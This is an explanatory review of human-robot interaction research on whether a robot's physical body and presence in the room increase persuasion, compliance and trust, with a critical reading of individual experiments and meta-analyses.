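# Does a physical body make AI systems more persuasive and harder to refuse?

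## What physical embodiment is and how influence is measured

Human-robot interaction is the field that studies how people respond to robots and how designers should build them. One of its oldest questions is whether a robot that only talks needs a body. The software behind a robot that gives health advice or greets visitors could run just as well on a phone, or behind a cartoon face on a monitor, for much less money. The claim that a body still makes a difference is called the embodiment hypothesis, and researchers have been testing it since the early 2000s.

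Part of that hypothesis concerns influence, meaning whether people believe a machine more readily, do what it asks more often, or find it harder to refuse when it has a body and is physically present with them. Experiments define both embodiment and influence differently, which causes much of the disagreement between them.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to individual users, defines physical embodiment as a robot's existence as a physical agent that is in the user's surroundings and can act through a material body. This definition combines having a body with being near the user, but a robot on a video call has a body without being in the room with the person watching. The two are easier to distinguish if "physical embodiment" means having a material body, wherever it is, and "physical presence" means being in the same room as the person.

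### From a text window to a robot in the room

The same program can give a person the same advice in at least five forms. It can use text, a voice from a loudspeaker, or a virtual agent, which is an animated character on a screen. It can also use a real robot, which the person either meets in the room or sees on a screen, usually by live video (a remote robot).

| Form | Voice | Visible figure | Material body | Same room |
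|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | no | no | no | no |
| Voice alone | yes | no | no | no |
| Virtual agent | yes | yes | no | no |
| Remote robot | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Robot in the room | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table is simplified. A smart speaker is an object in the room too, but researchers usually class it as disembodied because its voice has no figure attached. Mutlu (2020), in *The virtual and the physical*, also describes blended cases, in which an animated character refers to real things around the user.

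The most obvious experiment, which compares a robot in the room with a text chatbot, changes all four columns of the table at once. If people comply more with the robot, the voice alone might explain it. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) warns more generally that when two communication media differ in several features, comparing them cannot show which feature caused the effect.

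A three-way comparison gets further. Suppose researchers run the same request through a robot in the room, a remote robot and a virtual agent that looks like the robot, and record the share of people who comply, C, in each group. The total difference then splits into two parts:

C(present robot) − C(virtual agent) = [C(present robot) − C(remote robot)] + [C(remote robot) − C(virtual agent)]

Comparing a robot in the room with a robot on a screen measures the effect of sharing the room, since both are real robots. Comparing a robot on a screen with a virtual character measures the effect of having a body, since the person sees both on a screen. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments with this distinction in mind and concluded that sharing the room mattered but having a body in itself did not.

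Few experiments can separate the effect of a robot's physical body from the effect of its being in the same room as the person. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 experiments that compared a physical robot with some weaker form of embodiment. Fifty of them compared only two forms, 11 compared three and 4 compared more. Adding a third form does not always separate the two effects. For example, they remain confounded when a voice-only condition is added to a comparison between a robot and a virtual agent.

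Comparing a robot in the room with one on video does not fully isolate the effect of sharing a room, because video also flattens the robot, usually shrinks it, and prevents it from touching anything within the person's reach. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, notes that people react more emotionally to a robot in the room than to live video of one, and that this may be partly because the nearby robot looks larger.

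*Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, a 2007 study by Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, varied the size of its virtual agent. The robot was Pearl, a "Nursebot" 53 inches tall with an animated mechanical face. The researchers projected the remote robot at close to life size, and they showed the virtual agent both on an ordinary monitor and on a large screen, where its head was 13 inches wide compared with the robot's 8. The large and small agents did not differ significantly in how long people talked to them, how much people disclosed or how people rated their personality. With 19 people in each of those groups the test was weak, but it does not support the idea that a large image can substitute for a robot. Similarly, in *Are robots social beings*, a pilot study with matched physical and virtual versions of one robot, people reported a stronger sense of a social being with the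 physical version even after the researchers controlled for size and distance.

### Five things that can count as influence

When a robot advises someone to floss every day, it changes an attitude if the person comes to believe that flossing matters or intends to do it. If the person flosses because the robot asked, that is compliance, whether or not the advice convinced them. Reported trust is how trustworthy the person rates the robot on a questionnaire. Reliance means acting on the robot's information when the person could have checked or ignored it. If they rely on the robot more than its accuracy warrants, researchers call this overtrust.

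Experiments need to measure refusal separately from non-compliance, because someone who misheard the robot counts as non-compliant too. Whether a robot is harder to refuse depends on how people respond when they would rather not do what it asks, so a good experiment also records objections, hesitation and how much urging a person withstood.

Deng and colleagues sort such measures into self-reported ones, which come from questionnaires and interviews, and observed ones, which come from watching what people do. The two need not agree, because rating a machine favorably requires no sacrifice, while complying with its request may take time or money or cause embarrassment. Compliance also depends on the request at least as much as on who makes it.

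The experiment with Pearl shows that different measures of influence can give very different results. Powers and colleagues had 113 people talk about their health habits with one of the four versions for 10 to 15 minutes. The robot followed a prepared dialogue and spoke aloud, and people typed their answers. The robot in the room got the best ratings, including the highest average for trustworthiness (4.33, against 4.04 for the remote robot and 3.64 for the agent on a monitor). People also tended to state stronger intentions to exercise, floss and eat salad after meeting the robot in the room than after meeting the remote one, but that difference was not statistically significant. When the experimenter then pointed to a bowl of candy bars and health bars, the form of the machine made no difference to the calories people ate.

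The order was reversed for memory. The robot or agent had mentioned several activities that keep the mind active, and people who met the virtual agents later recalled an average of 2.5 of them, compared with 2 for the remote robot and 1.4 for the robot in the room. Powers and colleagues suspect that the robot in the room was distracting. If so, a body can draw attention to the speaker and away from the message, which is a drawback for a robot meant to inform people.

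In a 2001 experiment that Powers and colleagues describe, a small robot rabbit and an animated rabbit each recommended names for colours. People felt closer to the robot, but the animated rabbit had more effect on their choices. *Human Robot Collaboration with Distributed and Embodied Intelligence*, an undated research poster, describes a simulated escape room in which 48 people received good or bad clues from a robot, a tablet or a voice. People were less willing to take suggestions from the robot than from the tablet or the voice. However, the study had six combinations of form and clue quality, with only about eight people in each.

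Trust ratings often do not differ between agents with and without bodies. *Responsible Personalisation* cites one study that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. The first study ran over several sessions, and people trusted the robot more in the later ones, so a single-session study could miss an effect that takes time to build. *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, a 2020 study in which people teamed up with one cooperative and one selfish agent, also found similar trust with and without bodies. But people identified more with the embodied team, and they judged the selfish agent less harshly when it had a body. Measuring trust alone would have missed this leniency, which is arguably the more worrying result.

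### Why a body might matter

Researchers' most common explanation is social presence, the feeling of dealing with a social being and not a device. The concept dates from 1976, when Short and colleagues used it to compare media for conversation between people. They argued that people feel closer to each other over a medium that carries more of their facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures. On this view, a robot in the room should create a strong sense of social presence, since no medium filters these cues. It should also be more persuasive, because social presence tends to accompany trust, attraction and persuasion.

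The evidence for that last link is mostly correlational, and some of it involves no body at all. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* cites a study of an online shop in which visitors who felt more social presence on the website trusted it more and were more willing to buy. So a machine can produce social presence without a body. The communication researcher Joseph Walther argued in 1992 that people adapt to a sparse medium, and that text can become as intimate as face-to-face conversation if they have enough time. An advantage for robots in a ten-minute experiment might therefore shrink over months of use.

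The other common explanation is evaluation apprehension, people's worry about being judged by whoever is in the room. Powers and colleagues take it from social psychology, where experiments have shown that people conform more and disclose less about sensitive matters in the presence of others. If people feel watched by a robot, they should respond in the same way. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) cites research in which people rated physical robots as more watchful and more enjoyable than other technology.

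The two accounts overlap, since it is hard to fear the judgement of something that does not seem social. But they predict different kinds of influence. Social presence should make a robot more likeable and more convincing. Evaluation apprehension could make people comply without being convinced, and that compliance might well stop once the robot has left.

Pearl's results fit neither account neatly. People wrote less about their own bad behaviour to the robots (about 16 words, whether present or remote) than to the virtual agents (23 words on the large screen and 29 on the monitor). Powers and colleagues read this as a sign that people felt judged by the robots. But if sharing a room makes people feel judged, they should have written more to the remote robot than to the one in the room, and they did not. People also felt a clearly stronger sense of presence with the robot in the room than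 with the remote one, but it did not influence them significantly more.

Mutlu doubts that one scale from weak to strong influence can describe such results. He thinks that people treat a character on a screen like a figure in a play, with a script and a set role for the audience, whereas a robot makes them wonder what it is and what it wants. His main example is a pair of studies in which people interviewed a virtual agent or a robot that looked away from them at humanlike moments. Looking away made only the robot seem more thoughtful, and it led people to disclose more only to the agent. But these were separate studies, and Mutlu acknowledges that errors in sampling or measurement could explain the difference.

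### Designs and uncertainty

Powers and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant meets only one form of the machine and the researchers compare the groups. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so people who are unusually obliging or fond of robots should be spread evenly. In a within-subjects design, every participant meets every version. This needs fewer participants, because each serves as their own comparison, but it is poorly suited to questions about compliance, because someone who has already refused the robot may refuse the screen version just to be consistent, or may guess what the experiment is about.

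Many experiments use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The method let researchers study conversation with robots long before robots could converse, but the operator is a source of error. An operator who knows which condition is running may answer faster or more warmly in one than in the other. In 2012 Riek reviewed 54 such experiments from 2001 to 2011 and found that only two reported measuring the operator's mistakes. Results from these studies describe how people treat a robot controlled by a person, and they apply to autonomous robots only to the extent that those robots behave the same way.

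The effect size is how large the difference between two conditions is. In an invented experiment, a robot asks people for a favour. When the robot is in the room, 14 of 20 people (70%) comply. When the same robot is on a video link, 9 of 20 (45%) do. The effect size is 25 percentage points, which seems large.

With groups this small, though, a few unusually helpful people could have produced much of the gap. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples, is √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20), or about 15 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed gap, from about −5 to +55 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

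An interval from −5 to +55 is compatible with no effect, a slight advantage for the video link, or a very large advantage for the robot in the room. Because the interval includes zero, researchers would call the result not statistically significant. That doesn't show that presence makes no difference, because the experiment was too small to tell. Many real experiments are even smaller. Of the 65 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 24 had fewer than 30 participants in total.

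The same caution applies when researchers pool studies. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined nine comparisons of social presence between robots in the room and robots on screens or in virtual reality. The pooled effect was a correlation of −0.12, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The paper takes the lack of a significant difference as a sign that virtual robots are viable substitutes in research, but the interval is too wide to establish that because it includes fairly large differences.

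Pearl's trust ratings also look less decisive on this reading. The robot in the room scored 0.29 points higher than the remote robot, but the standard errors that Powers and colleagues report give a rough interval from −0.15 to +0.73, which includes zero. Their significant result for presence came from testing six personality traits together, so it does not establish a difference in trust specifically. The robot in the room scored 0.69 points higher on trust than the agent on the monitor, with an interval of about 0.14 to 1.24, which excludes zero, but that comparison changes the body and the room together.

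## The same agent in the room and on a screen

An experimenter can isolate the effect of physical presence by keeping the agent's words and behaviour the same and changing only whether it is in the room or on a screen. Researchers have run experiments close to this since the early 2000s, using robots that followed a script or fixed program or were controlled by a hidden operator. Whether the robot had more influence in the room than on a screen depended heavily on what people had to do.

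### Requests that people can refuse

The clearest effect on behaviour comes from a 2008 experiment at Yale. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues, 2012) reports that Bainbridge and colleagues found significantly more compliance with a robot in the room than with a video of the same robot. The humanoid robot worked with each participant on simple book-moving tasks, either in person or over a live video feed. People readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both forms, but when it made the odd request to throw books into a bin, they were more likely to comply if it was in the room. They also kept a greater distance from the robot in the room and found the interaction with it more positive overall.

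Unclear gestures probably do not explain the gap in compliance. Video flattens depth, so people watching the screen may have been unsure where the robot was pointing. The Yale researchers tested this with a third condition that added three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures unambiguous. People still complied more with the robot in the room.

That leaves at least two explanations. Someone who can see that a robot is pointing at a bin may still wonder whether the request is a mistake. Sharing a room with the robot might make people more willing to trust that there is a good reason for the request. Or it might make refusing more awkward, so that people complied without being convinced. What people did with the books doesn't show which explanation is right. The result on distance is weaker evidence of a social response, because people steer around any solid object, and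 a robot on a screen isn't something they could bump into.

Komatsu (2010), in *Comparison an On-screen Agent with a Robotic Agent*, tested a friendlier request. Twenty Japanese students played a puzzle video game beside either PaPeRo, a robot about 40 cm tall, or a 15 cm animated version of it on a monitor. A hidden experimenter operated both. After a minute, the agent said it was getting bored and invited the student to play *shiritori*, a Japanese word game. If the student ignored or declined the invitation, the agent repeated it every minute until the 20-minute session ended.

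Eight of the ten students with the robot agreed to play, against four of the ten with the animation. Students in both groups looked at the agent for less than 50 seconds of the 20 minutes, so any extra influence the robot had did not depend on much visual attention. But the groups were very small, and Komatsu reports a p-value of 0.067, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the form of the agent made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which Komatsu names as the test used, gives about 0.17 for these counts when it allows for a difference in either direction. The robot was also much bigger than the animation, and it differed in both having a body and being in the room, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

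Ahmad and Refik (2022) studied obedience to exam rules in *"No Chit Chat!" A Warning From a Physical Versus Virtual Robot Invigilator*. They programmed a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, to supervise pairs of people taking five-minute programming quizzes. A simulated Nao on a screen ran the same program, and neither needed an operator. The software tracked each person's head, issued a warning after three glances towards the neighbour's paper, and told people to be quiet when it detected speech. To tempt people to cheat, the researchers printed the answers to each person's quiz on the back of the other person's paper and offered vouchers worth up to £5 for correct answers.

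All 26 participants took one quiz under each invigilator. On average, they talked 1.54 times under the virtual invigilator and 0.73 times under the physical one, a statistically significant difference. They peeked almost equally often, 0.50 times under the virtual invigilator and 0.42 under the physical one. Five people tried to cheat under the virtual invigilator and three under the physical one. Average trust ratings were almost identical.

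The result on talking is less secure than it looks, because the analysis treats the 26 participants as independent even though they took part in pairs. People in a pair talk to each other, so the data are closer to 13 independent observations. Talking was also only one of three kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tested. So few people tried to cheat that the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in cheating.

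Ahmad and Refik also showed short videos of both invigilators to 76 people online, and 68% preferred the physical robot, a statistically significant majority. A similar share, 65%, preferred it in the live experiment, but that result was not significant because the sample was smaller. The online viewers were never in a room with either machine, which suggests that people may prefer the physical robot more because it has a body than because it is nearby.

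### A real robot on a video link

Kidd and Breazeal argued in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004) that a robot's advantage comes from being a real object, wherever it is. They based this on two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In the first study, 32 people each moved coloured blocks at the request of a robot, an animated copy of the robot and a human. A partition hid everything except the eyes, so that the three would look and act as much alike as possible. People rated the robot as more enjoyable, credible and informative than the animation, but not as fairer or more reliable. The reported statistics probably overstate how certain these differences are. Degrees of freedom reflect the number of independent observations, and the study reports over 2,300 of them, which suggests that the analysis treated every questionnaire answer as if it came from a different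 person.

The second experiment compared the robot in the room with the same robot on television. Kidd and Breazeal built a new robot that had a face and could lean across the table towards the participant. Half of the 82 participants sat opposite the robot, and the other half sat opposite a 20-inch television that showed it live from the next room. Participants spent four or five minutes either on a lesson that the robot read aloud or on the desert survival problem, in which people rank items by how useful they would be after a crash in the desert. Afterwards, the in-room and television groups did not differ significantly on any of eight rating scales, which included trustworthiness, reliability and engagement.

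Kidd and Breazeal concluded that being in the same room as the robot made no difference and that the robot's physical reality explained its advantage in the first experiment, but the evidence does not quite support this. The second experiment had no animated character, so it could not show that a remote robot does better than one. With about 41 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate advantage for the robot in the room. The results also provide little evidence about influence. *Sociable Robots* (Kidd, 2003), the master's thesis behind the paper, lists persuasiveness among the qualities measured, but it is not one of the paper's eight scales. For the second experiment, the paper reports only ratings, not whether people followed the robot's advice.

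This conclusion is also the opposite of Li's, which was that sharing the room mattered and having a body did not. The health interview with Pearl helps explain how both patterns can occur. On some of Powers and colleagues' measures, people responded similarly to the present and remote robots but differently to the animated agents. They talked to either robot for almost 14 minutes and to the agents for about 13, and they wrote less about their own bad behaviour to either robot than to the agents. On other measures, people responded differently to the robot in the room than to the remote robot or the agents. They gave the conversation an average score of 5.4 for helpfulness and enjoyment when Pearl was in the room, 5.0 when she was on a screen and about 4.8 or 4.9 with the agents. Wainer and colleagues (2007, cited by Leyzberg and colleagues) likewise found that people rated a robot in the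 room as more attentive and helpful than either a video of it or a simulation.

To measure disclosure, Powers and colleagues asked people whether they had, for example, ever said something to hurt someone's feelings. People wrote fewer words about such things to the robots, but they were not reliably less likely to admit them. Embarrassment could explain the shorter answers, but so could distraction, since people also remembered less of what the robots told them.

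The evidence on snacks is mixed. The 2007 paper found no difference in calories, but Leyzberg and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by the same four researchers as showing that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after advice from a robot in the room than after the same advice from a robot on video or an on-screen agent. Both results can be true, because someone who takes two health bars instead of one candy bar has made a healthier choice without necessarily eating fewer calories. The 2008 result therefore does not show that a robot gets people to eat less.

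### Recommendations and rankings

In the 2001 rabbit experiment, the animated rabbit influenced people's choice of colour names more than the robot rabbit did. Later work by the same Japanese research group suggests that this depended on where the colours were shown. Shinozawa and Yamato's *Effect of Robot and Screen Agent Recommendations on Human Decision-Making* (2007) describes six groups totalling 178 people. Each person looked at 30 colours and chose between two names for each, such as vermilion and carmine. There were no correct answers, and most people did not know the names well.

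Some people chose without advice. Others got advice from a 30 cm robot rabbit or an animated rabbit of similar height, with the same synthetic voice and matching gestures. The rabbit endorsed one of the names as its personal opinion. If the person chose that name, the rabbit nodded and made an approving comment. Otherwise it bowed and shook its head. In half of the groups, people saw the colours and names on a computer display. In the other half, they saw the colours on printed plates and chose a name by pressing a button on a box.

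When the colours were on the display, only the animated rabbit shifted choices significantly compared with no advice (p = 0.043). When they were on printed plates, only the robot did (p = 0.003), and it also had significantly more influence than the animation (p = 0.042). Shinozawa and Yamato argue that an agent works best when it belongs to the same space as what it is talking about. They doubt that pointing alone explains the result, since the display was also in the room and the robot could point at it.

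This experiment provides good evidence that the same robot can gain or lose its advantage when only the surroundings change. For tasks on a screen, the difference between the animated rabbit and the robot was not significant, so the experiment does not show that animations are better there. The robot's presence was also not enough by itself. The robot turned its head to keep facing the person, and when the researchers switched this off for another 30 people, its advice no longer had a significant effect.

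Survival problems like the one Kidd and Breazeal used allow a more direct measure of persuasion. A person ranks the items, discusses them with an agent that has a ranking of its own, and then ranks them again. Artstein, Traum and colleagues, in *Listen to My Body* (2017), measured disagreement as the share of pairs that the person and the agent put in opposite order. If the person puts water above a mirror and the agent puts the mirror above water, that pair counts as a disagreement. The agent's influence is then

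influence = disagreement before the discussion − disagreement after it

The researchers at the University of Southern California recruited 40 people with a median age of 44. Each person discussed one survival problem with Niki, a Nao robot, and another with Julie, a voice with a still picture of a woman. A hidden operator chose both agents' replies from the same set of written lines. Everyone then talked with both agents about which artworks to save from a burning museum.

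Both agents moved people towards the agents' rankings on all three problems, with no significant difference between the two. People reported more rapport (a feeling of warmth and connection) with the robot. They also trusted it more and believed it was more persuasive, and three quarters said they would prefer to talk to it again. But people who felt more rapport did not change their rankings more. Agents had more influence after a short chat about things like music and travel, but the agent that chatted was always the second one people worked with, so practice with the task could also explain that result.

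Artstein and colleagues did not try to isolate the effect of the body. Niki looked like a child and some people found his voice hard to understand, while Julie sounded like an adult and people liked her voice. These differences could have cancelled out a real advantage from the robot's presence. Still, two earlier studies they summarise also found no measurable gain in persuasion. Takayama, Groom and Nass (2009) compared a robot with a disembodied voice on the desert problem. People liked the robot more than the voice when it agreed with them and less when it disagreed. Adalgeirsson and Breazeal (2010) compared a robot that could move and gesture with a static interface. People reported a greater sense of presence and more trust, cooperation and engagement with the moving robot.

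Ranking tasks can detect an effect of presence, at least between people. Artstein and colleagues also cite a 2001 experiment in which people were less persuaded on a lunar survival problem when their human teammates joined by teleconference than when they met face to face. None of the three robot studies is large enough to rule out a small effect for robots, but together they make it unlikely that a robot's body makes people much more likely to accept ordinary arguments about which items matter most.

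### Lessons from a robot tutor

Teaching is a different kind of influence, because pupils have to understand and use what the tutor tells them. Leyzberg and colleagues had 100 people solve four nonograms, logic puzzles in which the player shades squares on a grid according to numbers beside the rows and columns. The tutor was Keepon, a small yellow robot shaped like a snowman. Three times per puzzle, the computer paused the game and the tutor gave a recorded lesson of 21 to 47 seconds on one solving strategy.

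Each of the five groups had about 20 people. One group had no lessons. Three received lessons that an algorithm picked to fit their weaknesses, one group from the robot in the room, one from a video of it and one from its voice alone. The last group also had the robot in the room, but it gave them randomly chosen lessons. The fourth puzzle was secretly the first one turned on its side, so the researchers could compare people's times on two puzzles of equal difficulty.

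| Group | Average time on first puzzle (minutes) | Average time on fourth puzzle (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Robot in the room, random lessons | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Voice, personalised lessons | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Video of the robot, personalised lessons | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| Robot in the room, personalised lessons | 12.7 | 7.6 |

Leyzberg and colleagues report that people who had the robot in the room and personalised lessons were significantly faster on the fourth puzzle than those who had the video (p = 0.03) or the voice (p = 0.02). The published averages and spreads do not support this. With about 19 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 1.1-minute gap between the robot and the video runs from about −0.7 to +2.9 minutes, which includes zero. They also report that the robot group improved by 5.8 minutes between the first and fourth puzzles, but their averages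 imply only 5.1. Perhaps some people are missing from one of the figures. If 5.1 is right, the robot group's improvement would not be significantly greater than the video group's either.

The result still runs in the opposite direction from the study with Pearl, whose presence seemed to make people remember less. One possible reason is that the game stopped during Keepon's lessons, so the robot was not competing with it for attention. Leyzberg and colleagues suggest that a robot in the room may have more authority or create a sense of peer pressure, but they did not test either idea. They also note that the presence of other people can worsen performance on demanding mental tasks, so peer pressure would not obviously help. The three groups given personalised lessons reported understanding them about equally well. The choice of lessons may have mattered as much as the body. People who heard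 well-chosen lessons from a voice finished faster, on average, than people who heard random ones from a robot beside them.

### Which tasks show an effect

The effect of presence seems to depend on how much room people had to change their behaviour. At Yale, nearly everyone was willing to greet the robot and move books for it, so presence could add little. People were torn about the request to throw books away, and there the robot in the room did better than the one on a screen. In the quiz, very few people wanted to cheat under either invigilator, so presence could do little to reduce cheating. A study that asks only for things people would do anyway, or would almost never do, will tend to find no effect of presence.

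The kind of response also matters. People throw away a book, join in a game or keep quiet in front of the robot, where refusing could feel rude or uncomfortable. In the survival problems they weigh up reasons and revise a list, and rejecting the robot's suggestion by keeping water above the mirror isn't especially rude. This would explain why robots in those studies were liked and trusted much more but had no more influence. It would also mean that a robot's presence affects compliance more than belief. But the evidence for the effect on compliance comes mostly from the Yale experiment, with weaker support from the word game and the quiz.

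The location of the task may also explain why results differ, and the evidence for this is clearer because Shinozawa and Yamato varied it within a single set of experiments. This explanation fits the Yale result, where the robot and the books were in the same room, and the survival study by Artstein and colleagues, where people ranked items on a tablet. It fits Leyzberg and colleagues' study less well, because the puzzles were on a computer screen and the robot beside it still produced the best results on average.

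None of these experiments tested the same people with the same robot on both an awkward request and a ranking problem, so differences between the robots could explain some of the pattern. Physical presence also doesn't always have a large effect when the request is unwelcome. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, a coach urged people to continue a tedious task when they wanted to stop, and whether the coach was in the room or on live video had only a weak effect on how far they complied.

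## What pooled evidence says about physical presence

Most experiments on physical presence are small and their results conflict, so several research groups have tried to combine them, but the groups also disagree. Li concluded in a 2015 survey that robots in the room are more persuasive, and Deng and colleagues found in 2019 that most experiments favoured physical robots. Liang and Nejat (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI*, calculated a fairly large average advantage for robots in the room. But in 2025 Esterwood and colleagues found no significant difference between robots in the room and similar robots on screens or in virtual reality headsets.

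The reviewers disagree partly because they combined results differently and partly because they included different results. None of them estimated the effect on compliance or persuasion separately.

### Counting results

For each of the 33 experiments in the survey, Li recorded whether people responded better to the robot in the room or to the version on a screen, and then looked for a pattern. Deng and colleagues also counted results by direction. Of their 65 experiments, 63.1% had results that only favoured the physical robot, 15.4% were mixed but leaned towards it, 15.4% were neutral and 6.1% leaned or pointed the other way.

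Counting results can combine experiments that measured very different things, but it weights every experiment equally and ignores the size of the effect. Twice as many students accepted the word-game invitation from Komatsu's robot as from the animation, but Deng and colleagues recorded this as no difference. A gap of a few percentage points in a very large experiment could have been counted as favoring the robot.

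A count of significant results can even miss an effect that is present in every experiment. Suppose that 70% of people comply with a robot in the room and 45% with the same robot on video, and that many laboratories test this with 20 people in each group. Only about four in ten laboratories would get a significant result, so a reviewer would count mostly failures. Counting can also overstate the evidence for an effect, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that found no effect, and a count cannot correct for the missing ones.

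Some of the votes in Deng and colleagues' tables are doubtful too. They recorded Kidd and Breazeal's television experiment as favouring the physical robot, although it found no significant difference. They entered the Yale book-moving study as three experiments with 59 participants each, all favouring the physical robot, whereas Liang and Nejat treat it as one study. They also counted the 2007 and 2008 Pearl papers separately, although both had 113 participants and probably describe the same experiment. On task performance, they counted the 2007 paper against the physical robot and the 2008 paper in its favour.

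The totals are also inconsistent. Deng and colleagues write that 57 experiments measured task performance, but the results they report add up to 52, with 37 favouring the physical robot, 12 neutral and 3 favouring the alternative. Their 71% success rate is 37 out of 52. None of these problems would overturn the majority, but they make the percentages less exact than they look.

*Responsible Personalisation* still cited this count in 2026 as evidence that a body improves performance, particularly when the robot acts as people's superior or subordinate. The idea about roles has weak support. Deng and colleagues rated each robot from 1 (subordinate) to 9 (superior) and suggested that robots acting as peers had less effect on how well people did physical tasks. Their two examples of peers were a robot that led older adults in chair exercises and one that told people how to sort objects into boxes,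 but they rated both robots 8 in their table. The only robot they rated 5, the midpoint, in that group of tasks was a drumming robot called Kaspar, and they counted its result as a success.

Both surveys also contain few experiments that isolate the effect of physical presence. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) found only four studies in Li's survey that compared people's impressions of a humanoid robot in the room with impressions of one on video. They found six publications in Deng and colleagues' review that compared any live robot with a video of itself, and in two of those the video did better. Li's conclusion that sharing a room with the robot matters, and that its having a body does not, therefore depends on far fewer than 33 experiments.

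### Pooling results

A meta-analysis uses the size of each result as well as its direction. Researchers convert every result to a common scale and calculate a weighted average, in which more precise studies usually count for more.

Liang and Nejat pooled 14 studies of robots meant to help people with everyday activities, health or learning. All 14 compared a real robot in the room with a real robot on a screen, so this review comes closest to isolating the effect of presence. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples. The average was 0.76 in favour of the robot in the room, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.15.

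They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. The weight of each study is

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the uncertainty in that study's own result and τ² is the variance of the true effect across studies. A large study has a small v. But if the true effect varies a lot, τ² is much bigger than v and the weights become nearly equal. The studies in this analysis ranged from 9 participants to 7,685, and because their results varied so widely, the largest probably counted only slightly more than a study of 60 people.

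Esterwood and colleagues used correlations instead, and weighted studies mainly by number of participants. They also corrected for unreliable questionnaires. Random error in a questionnaire's measurements makes any real difference look smaller, so this kind of analysis divides the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.80, a correlation of −0.20 becomes −0.20/√0.80, or about −0.22. The study's weight also falls, so 50 participants count as roughly 40.

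A negative correlation presumably means that people gave lower scores to the robot on a screen or in a headset.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation | 95% interval | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.015 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Social presence, screens only | 7 | −0.25 | −0.57 to 0.04 | 77% |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |

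The two papers' numbers conflict less than their conclusions do. For groups of equal size, g converts to a correlation by the formula r = g/√(g² + 4), so Liang and Nejat's average g of 0.76 equals a correlation of about 0.36, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.50. If the minus signs do mean lower scores for the virtual versions, the intervals for social presence and engagement overlap with that one, because they allow an advantage for the robot in the room of up to 0.41 on the correlation scale. Only the result for anthropomorphism is hard to reconcile with an advantage as large as Liang and Nejat's, and it concerns how humanlike people find a robot, not whether they find it useful or do what it asks.

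The row for screens is the most relevant for comparing a robot in the room with one on a monitor. In virtual reality, the average difference in social presence was almost zero (−0.001), but that figure comes from four studies and its interval runs from −0.45 to 0.45. Intervals this wide can't show whether the type of display matters, though Esterwood and colleagues conclude that it probably doesn't.

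The averages also depend on which studies the reviewers left out. Esterwood and colleagues had usable data on social presence from twelve studies and removed three as outliers. Deng and colleagues had counted two of those three, the 2008 paper about Pearl and a 2004 paper with two experiments on social robots, as favouring physical robots. Esterwood and colleagues report that putting the outliers back did not significantly change the results. Liang and Nejat's 14 studies do not include Kidd and Breazeal's comparison of a robot in the room with one on television, which found no difference. They mention it only in their introduction, where they misdescribe the desert survival problem as "a dessert-serving task".

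### When the studies disagree with each other

The last column of the table shows heterogeneity, meaning how much the results of the studies differ beyond what chance would produce. The calculation starts with a quantity called Q, which adds up the squared distances between each study's result and the average, weighted by precision. If all the studies were measuring the same true effect, Q would be close to its degrees of freedom, which is the number of studies minus one. I² is the share of Q above that level:

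I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q

For anthropomorphism, Q was 28.11 with 11 studies, so I² is (28.11 − 10)/28.11, or 64%. Roughly two thirds of the variation between the studies reflects real differences in what they found, and the rest is sampling error. (The paper prints Q as 3.87 for social presence and 3.2 for engagement, which would make I² zero. The decimal points seem to have slipped, since 38.7 and 32 give the reported 79% and 75%.)

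The variance of the correlations shows how far apart the true effects are, which I² can't show because it is a percentage. For social presence, Esterwood and colleagues report a variance of 0.12. If 79% of it is real, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.31. Most of them would then fall between about −0.7 and +0.5, so the average of −0.12 might describe hardly any settings. In some settings, people would feel a much stronger sense of a social being when the robot is in the room, and in others they would feel it more with the virtual version.

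In Shinozawa and Yamato's rabbit study, the robot's advantage depended on where the colours were shown. A meta-analysis that averaged the results for printed plates and for the display would report a modest effect and hide this difference, which is the finding that matters most to someone deciding where to put a robot.

Researchers have split the studies into subgroups to find out why their results differ. Esterwood and colleagues compared screens with virtual reality and, for engagement, questionnaires with observed behaviour. Liang and Nejat compared humanoid with other robots, adults with children, different types of activity, and spoken with unspoken interaction. None of these splits explained the differences, which isn't surprising because many of the subgroups contained only two to five studies. Nobody has tested whether the location of the task or how unwelcome the request was explains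 them, though the individual experiments suggest both.

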